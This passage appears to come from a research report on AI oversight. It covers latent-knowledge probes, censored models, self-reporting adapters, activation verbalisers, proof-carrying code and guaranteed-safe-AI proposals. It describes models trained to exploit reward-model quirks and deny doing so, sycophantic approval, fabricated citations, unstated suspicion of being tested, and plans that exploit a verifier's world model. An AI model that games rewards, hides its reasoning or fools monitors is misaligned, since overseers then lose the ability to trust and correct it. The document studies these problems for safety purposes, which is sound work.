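The hardest test combined Bob's prompts with more difficult questions. The probes learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then faced the hardest quarter of Bob's. In addition, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. To put the results on a scale, Mallen and colleagues measured a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well a probe fitted to Bob's wrong answers separates true from false on his prompts, and the ceiling is how well a probe fitted to correct answers does on Alice's. The share of the gap that a probe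 recovers is

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On the hard questions, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling (76% if calculated from these rounded figures). The same probe recovered 89% when only the name changed and the questions were no harder than the training ones.

Both percentages are shares of the gap in AUROC, not of questions answered correctly. An AUROC of 0.79 means the probe ranked a true answer above a false one 79% of the time. Even the ceiling is well below 1, so the models did not clearly represent the answers to some hard questions. Results also varied by subject, with the best probe recovering 92% of the gap on whether a review was positive but only 40% on science questions.

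Contrast-consistent search did worse, recovering 54% of the gap when it used Alice's easy questions and only 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. It was attractive mainly because it could learn from questions nobody can label, but here those questions made it less accurate.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect that something was wrong without working out the right answer. They recorded probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the scores were on new questions. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Unusual scores show that the model is working in an unfamiliar way, which could also happen when its answer is correct.

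### Trusting a probe where nobody has labels

The experiment with Alice and Bob rules out that the probes succeed simply by predicting the model's own answer, but it can't rule out that they predict what a well-informed person would say. The researchers could grade the hard questions only because people or ordinary software can answer them. On all of these questions, the truth and informed opinion agree, so a probe for either gets the same score. But the overseer wants to use the probe on questions where informed opinion may be wrong.

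The choice of layer has a similar weakness. Mallen and colleagues recommend the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on its training questions as it does in the best layer. An overseer can apply this rule without knowing whether the model is being truthful. But the researchers proposed it partly because middle layers had done better on Bob's prompts, which they could measure only because they had the answers. A different kind of model might need a different rule, and nobody would have the labels needed to find it.

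Defenders of probes can reply that a probe trained on easy questions could have failed on hard ones. A probe that had learned a shortcut for small sums, for example, would have failed on large ones. Each success rules out some of the ways the probe could be useless, so it should raise an overseer's confidence, though by less than a test on the questions she cares about.

Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can also be useful without being very accurate, as long as it makes different mistakes from the overseer's other sources. But like an extra critic in recursive reward modelling, a probe adds little if it shares the overseer's blind spots, and a probe that predicted informed opinion would share them. Researchers could check for this by probing an older model on questions that experts of its time got wrong and that later measurements settled. If the probe's answers matched the later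 measurements, it would be tracking something other than opinion.

Another doubt is that a model that had learned to please evaluators throughout its training might not separate the truth from the pleasing answer as neatly as the quirky models do. The quirky models had learned the facts before anyone taught them Bob's mistakes, and those mistakes follow a simple rule triggered by a name. The researchers also taught the mistakes using a small set of extra weights, which may have left the original knowledge mostly intact. When they retrained all the weights, the best probe's share of the gap fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model.

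### Knowledge that developers trained models to suppress

Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often give false answers about these topics but occasionally give true ones, so they must have some of the relevant knowledge. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used such models to study concealment that no researcher had planted, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They wrote 90 questions on 12 topics, compiled more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model's answers, and had another model check each fact.

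The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. One small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts. After training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. The training examples contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have had them already. Some methods seem to have worked by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty, since ordinary chat examples also made answers more truthful. No method removed all the falsehoods.

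The researchers also fitted probes to pairs of identical statements. In one pair, the model states that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to give false information. The statement is true both times, so the probe learns to detect something about the instruction. It still helped to identify false answers on censored topics, which suggests that the models represent some of those answers as false. However, the researchers chose the wording of the instructions and the layer to probe by comparing results on several labelled sets, including one of answers to censored questions. An overseer looking for an unknown secret could not make that comparison.

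A simpler method beat the probe on Qwen3-32B, the larger of the two main models. The researchers showed the model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. Its verdicts were nearly as good as those of an uncensored model. Its developers had presumably trained it to avoid making certain statements, but not to misjudge them when they came from someone else. A model that had learned to deceive its evaluators more generally might both avoid such statements and misjudge them.

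Censored models are a more natural test than quirky ones, but the censored facts are still ones that people know, since otherwise nobody could have compiled the list of 1,500.

### Can a supervisor tell from the text alone?

When a model grades its own answer, the supervisor still sees only text. Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that such a supervisor cannot reliably tell an honest answer from a plausible fabrication. In their example, someone asks a model what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The honest response is to report the conclusion if the study exists and to decline if it doesn't.

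The first theorem concerns a model whose response depends only on the question. To be honest both when the study exists and when it doesn't, the model would have to answer with probability at least 1 − ε and also decline with probability at least 1 − ε. These probabilities add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so no such model exists. The proof is correct, but it describes a model with no information about whether the study exists. Real models get such information from their training text, so the theorem has little bearing on knowledge that a model has and conceals.

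The other theorem is closer to the overseer's problem. In it, the model has access to documents and the supervisor can do only a limited amount of checking. If a citation would take more checking than she can do, she sees the same text whether it is real or fabricated, and gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no learning algorithm relying on her rewards can produce a model that cites the study when it exists and declines when it doesn't. The argument shows only that her feedback on uncheckable citations can't teach the difference. A model might still learn honesty from citations she can check and apply it to the rest. Like the impossibility theorems for eliciting latent knowledge, this one shows that the reward doesn't guarantee honesty, but not that honesty can't arise anyway.

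The experiments support a weaker claim, that internal signals add useful information. Models from four families were asked how confident they were in their answers. The AUROC for telling correct answers from fabrications was 0.28 to 0.36, so the models tended to be more confident in fabrications. A supervisor who knew this could reverse the scores and get 0.64 to 0.72, so the text was still informative. Combining several features of the text never gave more than 0.70 across all the models.

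Mason and Anand then used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next words, and reached 0.757. The signal was reversed for citations, because the models were more certain of invented references than of real ones. The theorem's conditions don't apply to a supervisor who can see inside a model, but she still needs labelled cases to learn how to interpret the extra signal.

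### Training a model to report on itself

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) gets a written report from a model, whereas a probe gives only a score. It adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that stays off while the model answers. The adapter is then switched on, and the same model reviews its answer as an "honest persona". The adapter can't affect the answer, so developers can make the reviewer as suspicious as they like.

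They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward model and to deny doing so. For example, the reward model supposedly preferred answers that mention a country's population. An outsider would not know that mentioning it was an exploit, so the comparison is an ordinary copy of Llama, which can use only the visible text.

| Reviewer | Exploits caught | Clean answers passed |
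|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Exploiting model, no adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Exploiting model with adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Same, limited to the original activations | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The reviews often named the invented quirk, which is good evidence that the adapter drew on knowledge inside the model. The bottom row qualifies this evidence. In the best version, the adapter is active while the model rereads its whole answer, which slightly changes the activations. When the reviewer had to work from the model's original activations, it caught fewer exploits. A version trained on the exploiting model's own answers still caught 96.6% of exploits under this restriction, but it passed only 78.0% of clean answers. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of several ways of prompting it.

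Half of the answers in the test contained an exploit. If only 1% did, the best reviewer would correctly flag about 97 of every 10,000 answers and wrongly flag about 465, so around five in six flags would be wrong.

The adapter also needs examples of honest reviews, which another AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote after seeing the model's responses with and without an instruction that encouraged bad behaviour. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that "we do not know what the model was actually thinking", and they filtered out examples where the model might have been unaware of its misbehaviour. The labels are therefore an outside judgement of what the model knew. The method also worked when the researchers left out every training topic related to exploiting rewards, so the reviewer had generalised beyond its examples. But the researchers had planted both the secret and the denial, and knew exactly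 what a correct confession should contain.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to get honest answers by changing how a model learns from flawed feedback, without reading its activations. They attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. When they use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in training and hope that the model will answer accordingly.

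In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition was right. Recognising a wrong answer earned 1 point, while wrongly agreeing with the user earned s points, with s varying from 0.5 to 1.5. A description told the model how suggestible the evaluator was. Trained without descriptions, the model approved 47.9% of wrong answers. Trained with descriptions and told that the evaluator was not suggestible at all, it approved 21.6% on average across nine training runs, three of which failed. In a separate experiment on political writing, the method raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the model had scored 82.0% before any training on the biased examples.

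The arithmetic experiment is also easier than the problem it stands for. Whenever s was below 1, telling the truth earned more than agreeing, so training included evaluators who rewarded honesty and the model only had to extend the pattern. Developers have no such evaluator to include for the undetectable tampering in the vault. A model told to satisfy an ideal evaluator might also simulate the best-informed person it can.

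### Putting activations into words

Some researchers train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and others named these models activation oracles in 2025, and showed that they answer better after training on reconstructing the text that produced the activations. Researchers can grade the answers when they know what the activations should contain, for example because they wrote the instructions the model was following. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that this limits training to questions that somebody can find the right answer to. Users who ask other kinds of questions have to hope that the oracle generalises to them.

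A method developed at Anthropic does not need such answers. One copy of a model turns a set of activations into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Both copies are trained to reduce the reconstruction error. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activations and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

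People want a true description, but the checker measures how good the reconstruction is. Anthropic explains that researchers can't check a description directly because they don't know what the activations encode. A description can therefore reconstruct well without being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions tend to get the theme right but invent details, such as naming a king when the text mentioned only his dynasty.

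The researchers therefore looked for other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another case, the descriptions indicated that the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted it back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

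Such checks are harder to do for a model's beliefs. The descriptions sometimes indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested but didn't say so, and nobody could confirm this. The researchers could show only that the descriptions mentioned such suspicions more often in tests than in real conversations, and that making the tests more realistic reduced these mentions. This is reasonable evidence that the tool detects suspicion in general, but it doesn't show whether any particular description is right.

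Anthropic's interest in such tools has grown partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim at a full understanding of how models work, but now prioritises research likely to help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques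 are still poorly understood.

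## Proof-carrying code: what a checked proof guarantees

Probes and written descriptions of a model's activations leave an overseer uncertain, but she can get much stronger evidence for some properties of ordinary software. Necula and Lee (1996) showed in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* how a computer can verify, before running a program from an untrusted source, that the program will obey a stated safety rule. They called the method proof-carrying code.

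They developed it for the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs run fast inside the kernel, but a faulty one can overwrite anything there, so kernels usually keep outsiders' programs out or slow them down with constant checks. Proof-carrying code replaces those checks with a single one at the start:

1. The host, here the kernel, publishes a safety policy. This sets out which operations a program may perform, which rules of logic a proof may use, and what the host promises about the state of the machine when it starts the program.
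2. The producer, whom the host does not trust, writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the program and the proof together.
3. The host runs a condition generator, which goes through the program's instructions and derives a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. A small proof checker tests whether the proof establishes that formula. If it does, the host can run the program as often as it likes without further checks.

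The host derives the formula to be proved from the program it received, so a producer can't get a dangerous program accepted by attaching a proof about a harmless one. Altering the program in transit usually changes the formula, so the old proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered program is safe too. A digital signature is weaker evidence, because it shows only who signed the program, and a trusted person can sign an unsafe one.

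### Reading one element of an array

Suppose a host stores n prices in an array, a[0] to a[n − 1], and lets outside programs look one up. Its policy is that a program may read a[k] only if k is at least 0 and less than n. A producer sends this program:

1. If i < 0, return 0.
2. If i ≥ n, return 0.
3. Return a[i].

The condition generator works backwards. Line 3 is safe only if 0 ≤ i < n. The program gets past line 2 only when i < n, and past line 1 only when i ≥ 0. The formula is therefore

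for all i and n: if i ≥ 0 and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n

The proof is trivial, because the conclusion repeats the assumptions. Suppose the producer had mistakenly written i > n in line 2. The formula would become "if i ≥ 0 and i ≤ n, then 0 ≤ i < n", which is false when i equals n. With ten prices, the program would try to read an eleventh. This program could pass a test suite that didn't include i = n, but no valid proof of the formula exists, so a sound checker will reject any proof the producer sends.

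The host's guarantees can make some tests unnecessary. If the host guarantees that n is at least 64, a program can read a[20] without a test, because the proof can use that guarantee.

But the proof does not show that the program returns the right price. Suppose line 3 returned a[n − 1 − i] instead, so that a customer who asks for the first of ten prices gets the tenth. If 0 ≤ i < n, then 0 ≤ n − 1 − i < n, so the producer can prove this program safe, and the host will accept it.

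A policy can require more. According to slides from the Lean project (2026), a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, provided the data fit within a chosen size limit. This guarantee is much closer to what users want. But a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy an equivalent theorem if its decompressor did the same. The theorem also doesn't cover files that the compressor did not produce.

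### The packet-filter experiments

A packet filter is a small program that examines each packet of data arriving from a network and decides whether to pass it to an application. Necula and Lee wrote four by hand in machine instructions for the DEC Alpha processor. Their policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and a small scratch area, and to write only to the scratch area. It also banned backward jumps, so every filter would finish. The policy didn't restrict which packets a filter accepted, so a filter that rejected every packet would have satisfied it.

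| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Program and proof, bytes | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 ms |
| Packets exchanged between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 ms |
| Packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as long as the programs. When it needed no human help, a theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, thousands of times longer than the host took to check one. The checker was about five pages of C.

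The filters ran about ten times faster than equivalents in the BSD Packet Filter, a standard system that checked memory accesses while a filter ran. The last filter in the table made up the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on the measured network.

These programs were very simple, however, and none had a loop. To prove something about a loop, a producer needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Necula and Lee wrote the invariants by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine, and they called automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. AI systems now help generate proofs. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe using two AI provers to produce machine-checked proofs about production cryptographic code. Nobody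 has to trust these provers, because the checker rejects bad proofs.

### Safe programs that the host rejects

A proof that passes a sound check shows that the formula is true, but a program without a proof may still be safe. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes the formula as a sufficient condition for safety, so a program can be safe even if its formula is false. Even if the formula is true, the producer may have failed to find a proof, or the host's rules may be too weak to express one.

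Some gap is unavoidable because of Rice's theorem, which concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program ever reads outside its array. Given any program P, one could write a new program that simulates P safely and then, if P stops, reads outside the array. Running the algorithm on the new program would show whether P ever stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

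The host avoids this limit because it only has to check a proof, not decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Each producer has to find a proof for just one program. But the limit does mean that any sound set of rules with a mechanical checker is incomplete, so some safe programs have no proof. If every safe program had one, a computer could decide safety by alternating between two searches. One would go through all possible proofs in order of length, and the other would run the program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, looking for a forbidden read. One of the searches would always succeed, which contradicts Rice's theorem.

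Sometimes a proof exists but nobody has found it. Suppose a program tests whole numbers one after another against a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and reads outside its array if a number fails. The machine-checked proof of the hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 shows that this program was always safe. Before then, nobody knew how to certify it without changing it. But the producer could have added a test of the index just before the read, and the proof would then have been as short as the one for the price lookup. Because producers can simplify proofs by making programs slightly slower, a demand for proofs excludes far fewer useful programs than one might expect from Rice's theorem.

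In Linux, the host has to find the proof itself. The kernel accepts small programs in eBPF, a successor to the BSD Packet Filter, and a built-in verifier analyses each one before it runs. Speakers at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2021) complained that this verifier may reject many safe programs, and that developers resort to awkward rewrites to get theirs accepted. They proposed that applications supply proofs instead. In November 2025 Hao Sun offered a design, *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, in which solvers with over 500,000 lines of code would find the proofs outside the kernel and a checker of about 5,000 lines would test them inside it.

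Sun reported that 403 of 512 previously rejected programs (79%) passed with this method. Alexei Starovoitov (2025) replied that Sun's collection held about 1,500 files and that many of the failures were similar, so the 403 successes may come from a few recurring patterns. They still show that the verifier had rejected many programs because of its own limits, not because the programs were unsafe. The idea remains under discussion, and Fink (2026) proposed a talk on it, *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, for a conference in October 2026.

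### What the host still has to trust

The guarantee holds only if several other things are right, and the proof check does not test them. Together they make up the trusted base. In the price lookup, a mistake in any of them could let an unsafe program through:

| Part of the trusted base | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Safety policy | It allows reads up to and including a[n] |
| The host's promises | The host passes n = 10 with an array of eight prices |
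| Condition generator | It overlooks one kind of read instruction, so nobody has to prove that those reads are safe |
| Logic | It includes the rule x + 1 > x, which is false on a processor where adding 1 to the largest number gives 0 |
| Proof checker | It accepts a step that does not follow |
| Hardware model | It omits something that the processor really does |

A mistake in the logic is easy to make. Necula wrote that he had chosen the rules of arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more when a proof needed them.

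The hardware model is harder to get right. Necula and Lee left out the processor's cache, timing and interrupts because they considered them irrelevant to packet filters. The Spectre attack, published in 2018, showed that such details can matter. A processor may guess that the test i < n will succeed and read a[i] before finishing the test. If the guess is wrong, it discards the result, but the read leaves a trace in the cache that can reveal the value to an attacker. The price lookup's proof would still be correct, because the forbidden read never happens in the model.

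In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel (2001) asked how small the trusted base could be. The condition generator in one system had 23,000 lines of C, and a bug there could lead the host to check a proof of the wrong formula. Hosts also had to trust data-type rules that people had justified only by hand.

Appel's version has no condition generator. It describes the processor directly in logic, as a relation between each state of the machine and the next. A read instruction has a next state only if the policy allows that address. When n is 10 and i is 12, for example, a machine about to read a[i] has no next state. A starting state s is then safe if the program can never get stuck:

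for every state t that the machine can reach from s, there is a state that follows t

The producer has to prove this, and every rule about types that the proof uses, from general logic and a few axioms of arithmetic. The host trusts a description of the processor instead of the generator. That description took about 1,600 lines of logic for a large part of the Sparc instruction set. Appel's project had written some 30,000 lines of proofs as well, but the checker tests those, so a mistake in them can't make an unsafe program pass. In 2001 the system was unfinished and could not yet handle records that a program modifies after creating them. Appel, Michael and colleagues later built a minimal checker, described in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, to reduce the trusted base further, but the policy and the hardware description still have to be right.

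Bugs in proof checkers are a practical concern. On 25 July 2026, somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. According to a security notice on Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted the disproof. Three days later, a researcher traced the error to a bug in Lean's kernel. A second checker therefore helps only if it rejects a false proof that the first accepts.

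### Where verified software has failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent when machines crash or messages are lost.

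| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar example program tested the wrong variable and so could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, an IronFleet build tool reported any program as verified |
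| The protocols that keep the servers consistent | 0 | |

One passage in the paper mentions four tool bugs, but the researchers list three, which is the number that the total of 16 requires.

They searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for mistakes in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement. For comparison, they read a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users to report faults.

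The pattern was similar for CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, compiled them with several compilers and looked for disagreements. They reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Six bugs in an unverified early stage of CompCert made it produce programs that gave wrong answers. Two more occurred because its model of the PowerPC processor set no limit on the size of a certain number, though a later tool caught the faulty output. CompCert also had a handful of crashes. Fonseca and colleagues put its total at 11 bugs.

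Yang and colleagues found bugs in every other compiler's middle stages, which rewrite programs to make them faster. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no bugs in its middle stages, which the proof covers. Testing can't rule out remaining bugs, but this result is strong evidence that the proof prevented errors that other compiler developers regularly make.

### Do these failures count against the proofs?

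*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, started an argument about what a checked proof guarantees. The post reported two faults, found by running a verified version of zlib on random inputs. One let an attacker stall the program. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. Lean's release notes (2026) record a fix on 14 April. Weissenbacher (2026) objected that both faults lay in code without proofs, and quoted the post's finding that 105 million runs had exposed no memory errors in the application itself.

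Weissenbacher is right about the theorems, since neither fault contradicts what was proved. But users run the whole program, and an attacker can do as much damage through the runtime as through the application. The title is misleading only if "correct" means "satisfies the theorem", and many readers would take "correct" to mean that the program works.

Chapar's proof assumed that the network delivers messages reliably, but the system sent them in a way that could lose or duplicate them. Its developers gave a similar defence, that the guarantee holds if the assumption does. That is true, and because the assumption was explicit, others could test it and find that it failed.

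Other gaps were harder to notice. Verdi could crash when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from verified code ran out of memory. The proof did not cover memory use, so the function could meet its specification and still crash the server. In IronFleet, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the altered system still passed verification. A repeated request for a bank transfer, for instance, could then move the money twice. IronFleet's developers said they had known about this omission and did not consider it a bug, but Fonseca and colleagues had not found it obvious from the specification.

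In the tool failures, by contrast, the certificate itself was worthless. A program that passes because the prover crashed has no proof, and neither does a false theorem that Lean accepts because of a bug. These failures matter more for proof-carrying code than for software from well-meaning developers, because an untrusted producer has a reason to look for them.

Proof-carrying code protects against one weakness of ordinary verification. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that when a proof fails shortly before a release, an organisation may weaken the specification until the proof passes. A producer of proof-carrying code can't do this, because the host sets the policy the code must meet. But if the host sets a bad policy, a program can have a valid proof and still do what the host meant to forbid.

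Fonseca and colleagues suggest looking for such gaps in a specification by breaking a program on purpose and checking whether it still passes verification. Their tool disabled randomly chosen pieces of IronFleet's code, reran the verifier, and rediscovered the problem with repeated requests. But somebody had to tell the tool which functions to try, and when a broken program passes, a person has to decide whether the specification should have required the missing behaviour.

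## Proposals to require proofs of safety from AI systems

Proof-carrying code lets a host run a stranger's program by checking a proof instead of trusting the stranger. Several researchers want to treat advanced AI systems the same way. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to build powerful computers that can run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a safety standard.

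The argument for requiring proofs of safety starts from the fact that even the most intelligent system can't prove something false. If people control the safety standard and the proof checker, they don't need to trust the AI system that writes a program or finds its proof. The checker can also be very small. One for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python.

Suppose a terrorist group wants an AI system to design a deadly virus. Under the proposal, the design software would release only designs with a proof that they are safe for people. Chips in data centres would run only certified programs, DNA synthesis machines would not start without a proof of safety, and drones would not take off without one. The attack would have to get past all of these checks. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug regulation, where a company must satisfy a regulator before selling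 a drug, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to verify large neural networks directly. Developers would use neural networks to discover useful algorithms, then have AI systems translate those algorithms into ordinary code with proofs. This plan depends on progress in automated theorem proving and in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Theorem proving has advanced at least as fast as they hoped. The best result they could cite was a 2022 system that proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems. Interpretability has been slower, and the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Nobody yet has a way to turn a large language model into code that a prover can handle.

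Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee control. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it holds in every situation that the axioms allow. They infer that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate the property, which a capable enough adversary may find. The inference is correct for a complete description of a machine with finitely many states, because a proof could check the states one by one. But a machine with 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A system can therefore be safe even if nobody could write down the proof. The argument still supports the weaker claim that an overseer without a proof often can't rule out an attack.

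### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A proof about a program usually relates its inputs to its outputs, but harm happens in the outside world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, therefore combine three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
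3. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model says.

The verifier's result may be a proof, or a limit on the probability of breaking the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory, but bridge builders also rely on safety margins and inspections, and don't supply machine-checked proofs.

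As an example of the three components, suppose a warehouse robot must never touch a person while it is moving. It needs one second to stop and travels at most 1 metre in that time. In the world model, people may move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 3 metres, it will always stop before they touch, because in that second the person covers at most 2 metres and the robot at most 1. The verifier can prove this without predicting what anyone will do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people this way because an accurate model of human behaviour would itself have to be an extremely capable AI system.

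### Where the argument passes from proved to safe

Let R be everything that could really happen when the robot is in use, M everything that the world model allows, S everything that satisfies the specification, and H everything harmless. The overseer wants to know that R lies within H. Her argument is

R ⊆ M ⊆ S ⊆ H

where ⊆ means "lies within". The verifier proves only the middle link, M ⊆ S.

If somebody runs towards the robot at 6 metres per second, R ⊆ M fails. The robot would have needed to start braking 7 metres away, so it may hit the runner even though the proof is correct. If the robot stops in front of a fire exit and traps people inside, S ⊆ H fails because the robot satisfies the specification and still does harm.

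Dalrymple and colleagues make the first link explicit in their definition of guaranteed safe AI, which requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification, and to overestimate them where feasible. Overestimating makes the link more secure but the system less useful. If the model assumed that people could run at 8 metres per second, the robot would have to brake whenever anyone came within 9 metres, so it might never move in a busy warehouse.

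Some effects depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work is harmless given what people know at the time. Then a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same work becomes dangerous. To cover this case, the world model would have had to allow for a pathogen that did not exist when the designers wrote the model.

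The last link, S ⊆ H, requires a formal definition of "harmless". Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many details of a person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, which is the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Another option is to write the specification in logic but let a neural network decide what counts as harm. A proof would then show that the network never classifies the advice as harmful, which doesn't guarantee that the advice is harmless if the network makes mistakes.

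Even specifications that look simple can leave gaps. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is "quite easy" to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the computer can satisfy this specification and still let the attacker in.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

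In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that the physical world is too complicated for such guarantees. He made four main objections:

- A proof about the physical world can at best cover a rough approximation of it, over a short time.
- The most worrying threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to model what it could do inside a human body.
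- Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the current state of the world, which people often can't collect.
- AI is unlikely to remove these obstacles before dangerous systems arrive.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They note that perfect knowledge of physics would not tell anyone whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation. Their reply is that a guarantee can allow for error in the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier proves that the system is safe for n steps if the model is right. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least

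(1 − ε)ⁿ

| Chance that the model is wrong, per step | Safe for 1,000 steps, at least | Safe for 1 million steps, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99% |

The calculation is sound, but the verifier can't prove the value of ε. Someone has to estimate it from experience, and the estimate may be too low if an AI system searches through many plans for one the model approves. The search may find a plan that exploits the model's mistakes, as the SmartVault's search could find plans that fooled the camera. The model would then be wrong more often than estimated.

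They also reply that an AI system can take control only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably. If such a system is possible, they argue, so is a sufficiently accurate world model. But an attacker has to predict the consequences of only one plan, whereas the overseer's model has to cover every plan the attacker might choose. The AI system's own world model may also be unreadable, in which case the overseer could not check it.

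Proponents' most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then examine the assumptions, but it doesn't resolve Dickson's doubt about whether anyone can make them accurate enough for the worst threats.

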